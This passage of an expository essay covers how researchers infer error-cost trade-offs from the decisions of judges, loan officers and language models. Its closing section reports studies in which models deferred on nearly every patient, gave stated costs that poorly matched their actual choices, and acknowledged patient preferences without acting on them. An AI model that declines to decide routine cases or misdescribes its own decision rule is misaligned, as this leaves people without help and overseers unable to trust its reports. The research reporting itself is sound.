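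Black defendants were less likely to be free before trial in both of the last two rows. The average of the two gaps, weighted by the number of defendants in each, is about 4.7 percentage points. Arnold and colleagues also adjusted for court and time, which reduced the overall gap from 7.2 to 6.8 points and the disparate impact to 4.2 points, or 62% of the adjusted gap. Other ways of extending the line gave a share of 79%, so their summary of "two-thirds" is somewhat cautious.

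The extrapolation is the weakest step, but only a large error in it would overturn the result. If the estimated share of potential offenders among White defendants is right, the share among Black defendants would have to be 51.6% for the disparate impact to vanish. Counting only missed court dates as misconduct gave a similar result. So did comparing release without cash bail, which suggests that the disparity did not come from judges misjudging what defendants could pay.

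About 87% of judges released White defendants more readily than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The size of the disparity differed between judges. The disparity estimated from the first half of a judge's cases strongly predicted the disparity estimated from the second half, which rules out chance as the main explanation for these differences. Disparities were smaller among newly appointed judges, lenient judges and those who saw more Black defendants.

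Arnold and colleagues looked for causes by fitting a model much like the one for radiologists, in which judges differ in both preferences and skill. They found evidence of racial bias: judges applied different standards to Black and White defendants at the margin of release. They also found statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses accurate information about a group to judge an individual. Suppose Black defendants have a higher average risk and a judge applies one threshold to everyone. When a file is ambiguous, she will estimate a higher risk for a Black defendant, so she will detain more Black defendants who would have behaved. The law forbids this even when the averages are correct.

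The judges also had less precise information about individual Black defendants, which reduced the disparity. A judge who learns little from a file keeps their estimate of the defendant's risk close to the group average, and a defendant of average risk would probably have been released, since judges released most defendants of both races.

Only part of the 4.2-point disparity can reflect how judges weigh errors, because statistical discrimination can arise even when error costs are the same for both races, and racial bias here again includes inaccurate stereotypes. The higher average risk behind some of this disparity may come from discrimination elsewhere, for instance if police re-arrest Black defendants more readily for the same behaviour.

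Replacing the judges with an algorithm would not necessarily remove the disparity, because an algorithm can use group differences in the same way. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) developed similar methods for checking algorithms used in bail decisions.

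## Appeal judges and refugee claims

Patients with undiagnosed pneumonia often come back sicker, and some released defendants miss court, so researchers can use these later events to count mistakes. No similar event reveals whether a court has misinterpreted a statute, and a country that deports a refugee claimant may never learn what happened to that person. *The Wrong Mistake*, a chapter on Canadian refugee law, quotes the Federal Court calling refugee decisions "among the most difficult forms of adjudication". Researchers study how often judges agree with one another to infer how they weigh errors in such cases.

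Here, acting means ruling for the side that brings an appeal. A false positive is allowing an appeal that should fail, and a false negative is rejecting one that should succeed.

### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose three judges vote on the same appeals, half of which should succeed. Each judge wrongly allows and wrongly rejects appeals equally often, and the judges' mistakes are independent. Judges A and B agree in 82% of cases, and C agrees with each of them in 66%. Let x be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, so that x is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two judges then agree with probability (1 + x₁x₂)/2, so the product of their x values is 0.64 for A and B, and 0.32 for C with either of them. If all three do better than guessing, x is 0.8 for A and B and 0.4 for C. A and B are therefore right 90% of the time and C 70%, and we can calculate this without knowing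 the right answer to any appeal. The method cannot detect a mistake that all three judges share.

Iaryczower and Shum (2012), in *The Value of Information in the Court*, applied a fuller version of this idea to 5,390 US Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 2008 in which all nine justices voted. Nine votes can form 512 patterns. They used the frequencies of these patterns to estimate two error rates for each justice and the share of appeals that should succeed. They let these vary with the type of case and with each justice's background, such as judicial experience and the party of the appointing president, so the estimate for a named justice describes a typical justice with that background.

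As in the model of radiologists, each justice has a level of skill and a threshold. The justice forms an impression of the case and votes for the appeal if the probability that the law supports it reaches the threshold.

In economic cases, Justice Stephen Breyer voted for an estimated 14% of the appeals that should have failed and 93.4% of those that should have succeeded. On the assumed bell curves, his cutoff was therefore 1.08 standard deviations above the average impression of a bad appeal and 1.51 below that of a good one. A good appeal is exp((1.08² − 1.51²)/2), or 0.57, times as likely as a bad one to give an impression exactly at the cutoff. About 61% of these appeals should succeed, so the odds are 1.56 before he studies the case. Multiplying 1.56 by 0.57 gives odds of 0.9 at the cutoff, or a threshold of 47%, so his error-cost ratio is 0.53/0.47, or 1.1.

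### One set of votes, two sets of costs

That calculation assumes that justices care only about getting their own votes right. If they care about the court's ruling instead, a vote matters only when the other eight justices are tied, and a tie is evidence about the case. Suppose each of those eight justices votes for 30% of bad appeals and against 13% of good ones. A four-four tie is about 12 times as likely when the appeal is bad. A justice who accounts for this and still votes for the appeal must be much more worried about wrongly rejecting it than that calculation implies.

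Iaryczower and Shum calculated thresholds both ways. The ratios below are for the justices who served together from 1994 to 2004, in disputes between private parties about what a statute meant, where the lower courts had agreed.

| Type of case | Error-cost ratios if justices care about their own votes | Error-cost ratios if they care about the court's ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic | 0.6–1.1 | 1.2–1.6 |
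| Basic rights | 0.9–1.2 | 4.7–5.2 |
| Federalism | 0.9–2.2 | 11–18 |
| Criminal | 3.2–4.1 | 52–76 |

The criminal figures are the least reliable, because that court heard only five criminal cases of this kind. Justices' votes in basic rights and criminal cases varied with their colleagues' ideology and qualifications. Iaryczower and Shum take this as informal evidence that justices care about the court's ruling. If so, the second column gives the better estimate for criminal cases, where the two estimates differ most.

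The choice between the two models has little effect on the paper's main result. On average, a justice votes in 44% of cases differently from how they would have voted knowing nothing specific to the case. The average is 38% for basic rights cases and 48% for economic cases, and individual justices range from 36% to 53%. These percentages include every vote against a justice's initial leaning, whether or not the vote was right.

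In a 2015 re-estimation, Hansen and colleagues reproduced the calculations but challenged the robustness of the results, according to FORRT's replication catalogue entry *The Value of Information in the Court*.

### Elected and appointed judges

*To elect or to appoint?* (Iaryczower, Lewis and Shum, 2013) applies the same method to 5,958 criminal cases that US state supreme courts decided between 1995 and 1998. Here, acting means overturning the lower court's decision. The ratios in the table are calculated from the average threshold in each group.

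| How judges get and keep their posts | Quality of information | Ratio if they care about their own votes | Ratio if they care about the court's ruling | Votes that information changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elected | 2.6 | 0.65 | 1.7 | 37% |
| Appointed, then face a yes-or-no public vote | 2.7 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 36% |
| Appointed, then reappointed by politicians | 3.6 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 48% |
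| Appointed for life | 3.7 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 61% |

Elected judges were the most willing to overturn decisions under either assumption. But whether they considered wrongly upholding a decision worse than wrongly overturning one depends on which assumption is right.

Judges who never face voters appeared to have much better information than judges who do, and the gap remained when the researchers controlled for the mix of cases and the political leanings of voters and politicians. However, the model treats agreement as a sign of good information, so a court whose members dislike dissenting in public would also look well informed. More than 80% of decisions were unanimous in courts with appointed judges, compared with 69% in courts with elected judges.

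### Canadian refugee claims

Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board makes the first decision on a refugee claim. *Unappealing* explains that the board had no appeal process of its own when the government set it up in 1989, so claimants had to take refusals to court. In the Federal Court, one judge reads the file and decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, a judge, usually a different one, holds a full hearing. Cases are assigned to judges quasi-randomly at both stages.

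Rehaag (2013), in *Thursday Thinkpiece*, analysed more than 23,000 of these cases from 2005 to 2010 and found that the outcome too often depended on who decided. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, reported that from 1995 to 2012 first-stage judges approved 14% of claimants on average, but four approved fewer than 5% and one approved 70%. The board's newer appeal division had a similar gap in 2017, when one member granted 8.2% of appeals and another granted 61%, according to Rehaag's testimony on openparliament.ca.

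It is harder to tell whether two equally severe judges would approve the same people. Norris used the second judge's decision to check the first judge's. If two first-stage judges approve the same share of claimants, but the claimants one of them approves succeed more often at the hearing, that judge is better at finding strong cases. Among judges who approved about 15% of claimants, the share of approved claimants who then succeeded ranged from 38% to 48%.

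Norris turned such differences into a measure of disagreement by assuming that each judge perceives the strength of a case with some random error and approves it if it seems strong enough. The median judge's errors varied slightly more than the strength of the cases did. Two judges with the same approval rate would disagree about 13.2% of all claimants, and each would reject 57.6% of the people the other approved. If both had approved 14% of claimants at random, each would have rejected 86% of the people the other approved, so the judges agreed more than they would have by chance, but not by a wide margin.

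These estimates assume that two judges who read the same file make unrelated errors. Without that assumption, Norris could show only that they would disagree about at least 3.6% of claimants and reject at least 15.2% of each other's approvals.

Judges disagree less as they gain experience. If every judge were in their first year, they would reject 74% of the claimants whom an equally severe colleague approved. The figure would be 54% after one year and 30% after ten. This suggests that judges differ in skill, although experience could also teach them their colleagues' view of the law. The consistency estimates are only weakly related to refugee lawyers' opinions of the judges, although Norris describes the two as highly correlated in the abstract. A judge whom a lawyer rated one standard deviation more consistent was about a tenth of a standard deviation more consistent in the model.

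Norris's thresholds are positions on a scale of case strength. They do not imply an error-cost ratio, because the model does not give the probability that a case at a given position deserves to succeed.

### Blackstone's ratio

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If his ratio describes the costs of errors, convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. With conviction as the action, the error-cost ratio is then 0.1, and a court should convict when the probability of guilt is at least 1/1.1, or about 91%.

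The number of guilty people the court acquits for each innocent person it convicts depends on the evidence as well as the court's values, so it need not be ten. Suppose a court tries 500 people who each have a 95% chance of being guilty and 500 who each have a 20% chance. With a threshold of 91%, it convicts the first group, including 25 innocent people, and acquits the second, including 100 guilty ones. That is four guilty people acquitted for each innocent one convicted. If the chances are 99% and 80% instead, the same threshold leads to 5 wrongful convictions and 400 wrongful acquittals, or 80 guilty people acquitted for each innocent one convicted.

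The counts also don't show how a court weighs the two errors. In the first example, a court that considered them equally bad would have a threshold of 50% and make exactly the same decisions.

Iaryczower and Shum's estimates for three justices in criminal cases show the same thing with differences in skill. The table gives the expected number of mistakes per 1,000 appeals, assuming that justices care about their own votes:

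| Justice | Wrong votes for the appeal | Wrong votes against it | Ratio of these counts | Error-cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas | 42 | 12 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Kennedy | 215 | 45 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Ginsburg | 403 | 51 | 8.0 | 3.3 |

The three weigh errors almost identically, but the ratio of their mistakes more than doubles as the estimated quality of their information falls.

Voting rules also change the number of errors. Iaryczower and colleagues simulated a rule requiring state supreme courts to be unanimous to overturn a decision. If elected judges kept voting as before, their courts would uphold 43.6% of the decisions they should overturn, even though no judge's view of the two errors had changed.

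In the Canadian data, about 14 of every 100 claimants got a hearing, and 8 of those 14 lost. Norris estimates that 19 would have won, rather than 6, if everyone had got a hearing, so the first-stage judges turned away about 13 people who would have succeeded. If the second-stage judges were always right, the first-stage judges made about 1.6 wrongful refusals for each needless hearing. Here too, the ratio does not show that the judges considered a needless hearing worse than a wrongful refusal, because judges who cannot identify the strong cases will make many mistakes of both kinds, whatever their values.

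### Disagreement about the law

For all their ratios, Iaryczower and Shum assume that each case has one correct answer and that every justice is trying to find it. They acknowledge that what they call bias may reflect "theoretical arguments about the law" as well as ideology.

Suppose eight justices read a statute narrowly, so that 400 of 1,000 appeals should succeed. The ninth reads it more broadly and thinks another 100 should succeed. She considers both errors equally bad, and by her own reading she decides 90% of good appeals and 90% of bad ones correctly. By her colleagues' reading, she votes for 90% of the good appeals and 23% of the bad ones (140 of 600). If we treat the majority's reading as correct, the model estimates her threshold at 28% and her error-cost ratio at 2.6. It also estimates that her information is worse than an equally careful colleague's, although she differs from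 the others only in how she interprets the statute.

Some of the estimates seem to reflect this kind of disagreement. In economic cases, justices appointed by Republican presidents had an average threshold of 42% when a vote for the appeal was conservative and 62% when it was liberal, which implies ratios of 1.4 and 0.6. A legal philosophy or a political preference could explain this difference, whereas a general aversion to one kind of error would not change with the politics of the appeal.

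The model assumes that all nine justices start with the same view of how often appeals deserve to succeed. A justice who expects most appeals to be sound may therefore appear to be afraid of wrongly rejecting them. Iaryczower and Shum tried letting the justices' initial views differ, but the estimates were unreliable.

Iaryczower and Shum also tested whether justices pool all their information before voting. If they did, two justices who split over one appeal should never split the opposite way in a similar case. But in 41 basic rights cases, 34 of the 36 possible pairs of justices did. Iaryczower and Shum conclude that justices keep some information to themselves. The reversals could also come from differences over the law, since "basic rights" covers issues as different as free speech and privacy, and a justice may read one right broadly and another narrowly.

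Norris tested for legal disagreement more directly. Refugee judges can overturn a refusal because the board ignored evidence or because it followed an unfair procedure, and some judges may care more about one ground than the other. If so, pairs of judges with similar views should agree more often than their severity and consistency predict. Norris found no sign of this. Knowing which two judges handled a case, or their sex, language or appointing party, did not improve predictions of the second decision. Norris concludes that most of the inconsistency is random error in reading the files.

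However, when the same judge happened to handle both stages, the errors had a correlation of 0.32. The judge may have remembered the file or misread it the same way twice, but a stable personal view of the law would have the same effect. The test on pairs would not detect such views if every judge's were different. Norris thinks refugee cases are too simple for so many separate views. But first-stage judges do not give written reasons, so they have little chance to learn how their colleagues apply the standard, and some of the 57.6% may be disagreement about what counts as an arguable case.

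## Loan officers approving and refusing credit

In lending, the costs of both errors can be measured in money. A false positive is refusing someone who would have repaid, which costs the lender the profit on the loan. A false negative is lending to someone who defaults, which costs the lender whatever it cannot recover. If a repaid loan earns $30 and a default loses $300, the lender's error-cost ratio is 10, and it should refuse anyone whose risk of default exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Researchers can compare this ratio with the one that loan officers' decisions imply. If the two differ, the officers have misjudged the risks or are pursuing something other than the lender's profit.

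### Bonuses at a British lender

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British company that makes small loans to people with poor credit. First loans averaged £290, at an annual interest rate of 663%. After a month, borrowers in good standing could top the loan back up to its original amount. The company's profits depended largely on how much borrowers used these top-ups over the next year or two.

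The data cover 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 loan examiners between 2012 and 2014. The company assigned applicants by rotation to the examiners on duty, but matched immigrants with examiners of the same background. Examiners decided only whether to lend, because the company set the amount, the interest rate and the repayment schedule. Some examiners were much more lenient than others, so the researchers could compare their caseloads to estimate what happened with marginal applicants, whom a lenient examiner would accept and a strict one would refuse.

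Profit in the table below is the total the borrower paid the company minus the total the company lent them, before running costs. The error-cost ratios come from applying the simple threshold formula to the default rates.

| Marginal applicants | Defaulted on first loan | Implied error-cost ratio | Long-run profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 45% | 1.2 | £334 |
| Native-born | 45% | 1.2 | £197 |
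| Immigrant | 43% | 1.3 | £767 |
| Younger | 50% | 1.0 | £340 |
| Older | 35% | 1.8 | £688 |
| Men | 51% | 0.9 | £171 |
| Women | 43% | 1.3 | £161 |

Overall, the examiners behaved as if a default on a first loan were about 1.2 times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid it. But the company made an average of £334 from borrowers at the risk cutoff this ratio implies. Unless each loan cost that much to run, the examiners were too strict, because the company would have profited from lending to somewhat riskier applicants and its own ratio was therefore below 1.2.

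The loan officers were strictest with immigrants and older people. A marginal immigrant applicant was worth £570 more to the company than a marginal native-born one, and a marginal older applicant was worth £348 more than a marginal younger one. Comparing average profits across all borrowers would have shown gaps of only £102 and £88, because those averages include borrowers who were well above the approval threshold (the problem of infra-marginality).

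The examiners' pay may explain this. They received a fixed salary and a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. Turnover was 62% over six months, so it was impractical for the company to wait two years to see how profitable each examiner's borrowers were.

The exact terms are confidential, but suppose an examiner earns £10 for each loan and loses £30 for each early default. She gains £10 if the borrower repays and loses £20 overall if the borrower defaults early. She should therefore refuse anyone whose risk of early default is above one third, which implies a ratio of 2. If the company doubles the deduction to £60, her ratio rises to 5, although her view of defaults hasn't changed. She has no reason to distinguish between two applicants with the same risk of early default, even if one will bring in £200 over the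 next two years and the other £770.

If the bonus drove the decisions, marginal applicants from every group should have had the same rate of early default. Dobbie and colleagues found no significant differences, but their estimates are too imprecise to support this explanation strongly. The true rate for immigrants could be anywhere from 25 percentage points lower to 20 points higher than for native-born applicants. The estimated rate for older applicants was 14 points lower than for younger ones, as we would expect if loan officers were prejudiced against older people.

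Comparing stricter examiners with more lenient ones provides better evidence. The second most lenient fifth of examiners refused 8.5 percentage points more applicants than the most lenient fifth, which reduced the default rate by 2.3 points. A machine-learning model could have achieved about twice that reduction with the same number of extra refusals, while refusing people at random would have achieved only 0.2 points. But profit fell by £29 per applicant, whereas the model could have raised it by £38, and random refusals would have reduced it by less. The examiners were fairly good at avoiding early defaults but bad at identifying customers who would be profitable in the long run. Across all applicants, lending on the basis of predicted long-run profit would have earned the company 21% more per applicant.

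The bonus may not explain the whole gap between groups. Among applicants with the same predicted risk of early default, the researchers' model predicted only £38 more profit from immigrants and £24 more from older people, compared with gaps of £570 and £348 among marginal applicants. Predictions from application files can understate real differences, and marginal applicants may differ from the rest, but causes other than the bonus may also have contributed to the gap.

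Prejudice is not an obvious explanation. In an earlier version of the paper, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018) point out that immigrants usually saw examiners of a similar background, and that the examiners tended to be older. Inaccurate stereotypes also seem an unlikely explanation, because they usually exaggerate a real tendency, and immigrants and older people were less common than others among the least profitable applicants.

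If the bonus did shape the decisions, the implied weights at least partly reflect the company's contract, and would change if the company rewrote it. Dobbie and colleagues conclude that long-run profits cannot always reveal what examiners want or believe, and that researchers should instead use the outcome the employer uses to judge examiners. Fear of blame may affect doctors' and judges' decisions in the same way, but no contract sets out how much blame each error brings.

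### Preference and belief on a lending platform

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, used the known financial costs of approving a borrower who defaults and refusing one who would repay to separate loan evaluators' preferences from their beliefs. They studied an Asian online platform that made loans of about $460, usually for about six months. Between January 2015 and September 2017, the platform received 311,200 applications, assigned them to its evaluators at random, and approved 44%. Women were more likely than men to get a loan.

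In the model, the evaluator estimates r, the chance that the applicant will repay, and approves the loan if

z[ra − (1 − r)b] − c + noise

is above zero. Here a is the profit if the borrower repays and b is the loss if the borrower defaults, both taken from the platform's records, while z is the weight the evaluator gives to money. The term c is a penalty that applies only to men. It represents a preference, because it makes approval less likely however safe the evaluator thinks the loan is. A separate term represents belief, by lowering the evaluator's initial estimate of r for men.

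The effects of an evaluator's initial belief and preference are hard to tell apart on a borrower's first application. Once the borrower has repaid a loan, the evaluator can judge him on his record, so the initial belief should lose its influence while the preference remains. About 38% of borrowers applied more than once, so Hu and colleagues could estimate both.

The preference and belief terms both favoured women. The preference term was 0.2390 and z was 0.0154, so evaluators acted as if lending to a man cost an extra 0.2390/0.0154, or about 15.5 units of the currency the model uses for profit. The belief term was −0.1042, which means that evaluators initially put a man's odds of repaying about 10% lower than those of a similar woman. For example, they would give a man a 47% chance of repaying if they gave a similar woman 50%.

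Separating evaluators' preferences from their beliefs about risk depends on how they learn. According to the estimates, they gave more than 99.9% of the weight to the borrower's conduct on the latest loan, and nearly all of that to whether the borrower had shown a positive attitude towards the debt. The model therefore counts almost any difference in how they treated men and women after the first loan as preference. But women defaulted less often than men, and this gap shrank only gradually as borrowers returned. An evaluator who still believed that men were riskier, even those with good records, would appear in the model to dislike lending to men.

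To measure the effects of the biases, the researchers used a month in which the platform had approved everyone, which avoided the selective labels problem. They simulated the evaluators' decisions with each bias removed, then trained machine-learning models on the repayment records of the borrowers approved in each simulation. The gap in the table is the difference between women's and men's approval rates among those who would repay.

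| Bias removed | Evaluators' profit | Evaluators' gap | Trained model's profit | Trained model's gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 151,047 | 9.7 points | 167,260 | 7.5 points |
| Preference | 155,037 | 6.9 points | 172,126 | 6.2 points |
| Belief | 156,958 | 5.1 points | 171,352 | 7.4 points |
| Both | 160,190 | 2.5 points | 174,535 | 5.6 points |

Removing both biases in the simulation raised the evaluators' profit by 6%. Removing a bias meant treating men as leniently as women, which increased the number of approvals. If the evaluators had been too strict with everyone, like the British examiners, lending to more people of either sex might have raised profits. The gain therefore does not show that they had underestimated men in particular.

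The models earned more than the evaluators and had a smaller gap, even when trained on loans that biased evaluators had approved. They were trained to predict repayment rather than approval, so the evaluators' bias could affect them only by influencing which borrowers were in the data. Removing both biases from the evaluators' decisions reduced the models' gap by only about two points, so most of the gap had another source, possibly women's better repayment record. A model trained to imitate the approvals would probably have inherited more of the bias, but Hu and colleagues did not test one.

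### Recorded facts and phone calls

The evaluators in that model may have disliked lending to men, and the British examiners had reason to ignore long-run profit. Officers can also make poor decisions because they use their information badly. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) measures this at a Chinese company whose loans to small businesses averaged 55,000 yuan (about $8,000) between 2011 and 2015.

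The company assigned applicants to officers at random. It charged everyone about the same interest rate, so the officers mainly decided how much to lend. The two possible errors were lending too little to someone who would repay and lending too much to someone who would not. Officers could see every recorded fact about the applicant and photographs of the business, and they could phone the applicant, family members or colleagues.

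Liu trained a model on the recorded facts to predict repayment, then used it to reassign the loans the officers had approved. Each month, the largest loan went to the borrower with the lowest predicted risk, the next largest to the second safest, and so on, with nobody receiving more than they had asked for. The company would have lent almost the same total, but its profit would have risen from 15.6% of the amount lent to 21.5%. A simple linear formula would have earned 13.5%, less than the officers did, so the improvement came from more complicated patterns in the data. In a version that learned only from earlier months, the model overtook the officers in its sixth month.

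The officers' decisions depended on between 25 and 56 of the recorded variables, while 147 were useful to the model. The officers also overreacted to conspicuous bad news, such as a sharp fall in cash flow. Such news was a real warning sign, present for 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who didn't, but the officers lent too little to borrowers with bad news, even allowing for the extra risk. More experienced officers were no better. In an analysis of the officers' values, this prediction mistake would look like a greater aversion to defaults.

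To measure what the officers learned from calls and photographs, Liu trained another model for each officer to predict their decisions from the recorded facts. The difference between the actual loan and the prediction should reflect information outside the file, along with noise such as the officer's mood. Loans that were larger than predicted tended to be more profitable, and officers who departed more from their predicted decisions had lower default rates. In the New York bail data, by contrast, the judges' departures from their usual decisions seemed to be mostly noise. This may be because the loan officers could phone people and ask questions, while the judges had only a brief hearing.

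Conspicuous bad news also prompted the officers to investigate. They spent 13% more time on borrowers with such news, and their departures from the predicted loan were more informative about repayment for these borrowers. An unusual figure may be worth a phone call because it could be a serious warning or a harmless accident. Hiding alarming figures might therefore help officers read the rest of the file, but it would leave them less sure whom to call.

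Liu assumes the officers were trying to maximise repayment, because their bonuses and promotion prospects depended on revenue from their loans, but cautions that this may not describe their goals exactly. A wish to lend as much as possible would not explain why they lent too little to good borrowers.

### Officers reviewing an AI recommendation

Since officers and models each have information or abilities that the other lacks, a lender might do better by combining them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender where officers made the decisions until 2020 and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to work alongside the system, partly because regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults.

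The AI system now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The system had recommended refusing 61% of them.

The officers' loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations. But the officers also approved credit lines that were 27% larger on average, at lower interest rates. Most of the difference in profit came from the larger amounts, so the officers' contribution is worth less if the company could have lent the extra money to someone else.

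The AI's profit is hypothetical, and the estimate may be too low. Chen and colleagues assumed that a borrower would have repaid the same proportion of the AI's recommended loan as of the actual one. Where the AI had recommended refusal, they assumed that the company would have lent the AI's suggested amount to someone else at the average interest rate, but they still used the original borrower's repayment record. The estimate therefore omits any gain from avoiding borrowers who failed to pay. This omission matters less because the company almost always recovered what it had lent. It could sue, or press borrowers to pay by contacting their relatives and business associates, and China has no personal bankruptcy. Defaults therefore cost the lender little, although its accounts don't include what borrowers go through.

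The data also lack refused applications, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping them. The officers rarely refused applicants whom the AI had approved, so few such refusals are missing. But the selective labels problem remains for applicants whom both the officer and the AI refused.

Even by this estimate, the officers reduced profit in about 43% of the loans. They did better when their written notes contained information that the AI lacked. An officer's contribution was higher by about 0.5% of the amount borrowed if a note mentioned relatives who might help with repayment, and by a similar amount if it explained a lawsuit or a strange cash flow. These differences are modest, but they are larger than the average contribution across all loans, which was only 0.2%.

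The officers did worse in several situations:

| Situation | Change in officer's contribution, as a share of the amount borrowed |
| --- | --- |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | −1.5 points |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.0 points |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than usual that day | −0.7 points |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | −0.5 points |
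| Loan approved just before or after a holiday | −0.4 points |

The result for shared provinces suggests favouritism. Officers may also learn more about people from their own province, but that knowledge should have helped the officers. This link is stronger evidence than most of the others because borrowers are assigned to officers at random, although borrowers from provinces that supply many officers may differ in other ways.

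Chen and colleagues attribute the first and fourth results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer's advice even when it is better. One officer told them that with over ten years of experience, "we have better judgement than the model". But borrowers with several debts may be hard to assess, and an officer who asks for documents again may have noticed something suspicious.

The officers' incentives changed during the study, which allows a test that Dobbie and colleagues could not do. Before July 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating officers, and the officers had reason to focus on the number of loans they approved. From July, the company evaluated them by giving equal weight to that number and to the default rate on loans approved over the previous 12 months.

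In the second half of the year, sharing a province with the borrower no longer made a significant difference to the officer's contribution. Information about the borrower's family and business prospects became more valuable. However, the losses associated with falling behind colleagues grew. The losses that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion also grew, perhaps because officers trusted their own judgement more when their pay depended on the result.

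The officers' employer had changed how it judged them, but an analyst inferring their values from their loans might have concluded that they had stopped favouring people from home. The new policy may not fully explain the change in their lending. At about the same time, the company separated the officers' department from the one that solicits applications, which could also have reduced the pressure to approve doubtful loans.

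## Language models making clinical decisions

Researchers who study doctors usually have to guess what a doctor believed about a patient's risk. With a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, they can ask for a probability, and they can repeat the same question many times without earlier answers affecting later ones. This makes language models convenient subjects for inverse decision theory. People already use them for medical advice, so how they trade off errors affects patients.

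In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred the error costs of three language models on four diagnostic tasks. Two tasks used real patient data on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that clinicians had designed for children with a fever and for crying infants. Acting here means diagnosing the disease. A false positive is diagnosing it in a healthy patient, and a false negative is ruling it out in a sick one.

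### From answers to costs

The researchers first described a patient and asked the model for the probability of disease. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model said it could not decide, they counted that as a deferral. They then estimated which costs for false positives, false negatives and deferrals best explained the model's decisions, given the probabilities it had stated. As in the intensive care studies, they assumed that the model was more likely, but not certain, to choose lower-cost actions.

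The option to defer creates two thresholds, much as the option to test does for a doctor. Suppose a false positive costs 1, a false negative costs r and a deferral costs d. If the probability of disease is p, the expected cost is 1 − p for diagnosing disease, pr for ruling it out and d for deferring. If r is 4 and d is 0.2, the expected cost is lowest when the model rules out disease at probabilities below 5%, diagnoses it above 80% and defers in between.

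In some settings the models deferred on almost every patient, and the fitted cost of deferring was close to zero. Yamin and colleagues interpret this as a very strong aversion to diagnostic errors. But deferring had no consequences in the question, whereas a doctor who defers has to order a test or see the patient again.

Constant deferral also gives very little information about the error-cost ratio r, the cost of missing a disease relative to that of a false diagnosis. Suppose a false diagnosis costs 1 and a model defers on every patient whose probability of disease is between 10% and 60%. Deferring must then cost no more than 0.4, the expected cost of diagnosing at 60%, and no more than 0.1r, the expected cost of ruling out disease at 10%. For any positive r, a low enough deferral cost satisfies both conditions.

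### Stated and revealed costs

To test how well a set of costs described a model, the researchers calculated the lowest-cost action for each patient and counted how often the model had chosen it. They tested both the costs they had fitted and the costs the model reported when asked. They also repeated the experiment with the model's own earlier probability estimate included in the question.

| Model | Decisions matching fitted costs | Decisions matching reported costs | Decisions matching fitted costs when the question included the probability |
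| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

The reported costs predicted the decisions poorly. For every model, the reported error-cost ratio was higher than the ratio implied by its decisions. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general made no difference for GPT-5 at high reasoning, with a match of 57.9%.

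The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. A model that always defers is also easy to fit. On the diabetes task, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of GPT-5's decisions at minimal reasoning, while the costs it reported matched none. That would happen if the model almost always deferred but reported a cost of deferring too high to justify doing so.

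Adding the probability made the decisions more consistent, but it also raised the fitted cost of deferral relative to that of errors. A hospital measuring a model's costs might therefore get a different trade-off if it used another form of the question, even for the same patients.

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, found a related mismatch when a prompt included a patient's preferences, such as putting quality of life ahead of length of life. Four models acknowledged the preference every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment was. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but that shift is four points, so the figure should be about 13% to 27%. The pilot used only two patient descriptions, and the models rated their own recommendations. A small shift may also be right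 if one treatment is clearly better for the patient whatever they prefer.

### Telling a model which costs to use

Yamin and colleagues also told the models what each error and a deferral should cost, then fitted the costs again. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the target, but some stopped short and others overshot. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings at high reasoning and 25% at minimal reasoning. This happened most often with DeepSeek-R1. The error-cost ratio moved the wrong way more often than the relative cost of deferring did.

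Correcting the models' beliefs about risk evidently changed other parts of their decision-making too. The researchers predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if it used the true probability of disease and kept its original costs. When they put the true probability in the prompt, the actual improvements had a weak negative correlation with the predictions (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when they allowed for the change in fitted costs, though some of that rise is automatic because they fitted the new costs to the decisions whose effects they were predicting.

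The procedure assumes that the probability a model states in one conversation is the one it uses to make its decision in another. Random errors in the stated probabilities had little effect. When the researchers shifted them by about 10% on average, the typical baseline ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. A consistent error would have a larger effect, as it did for the doctor who doubled every risk.

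### Newer models in emergency triage

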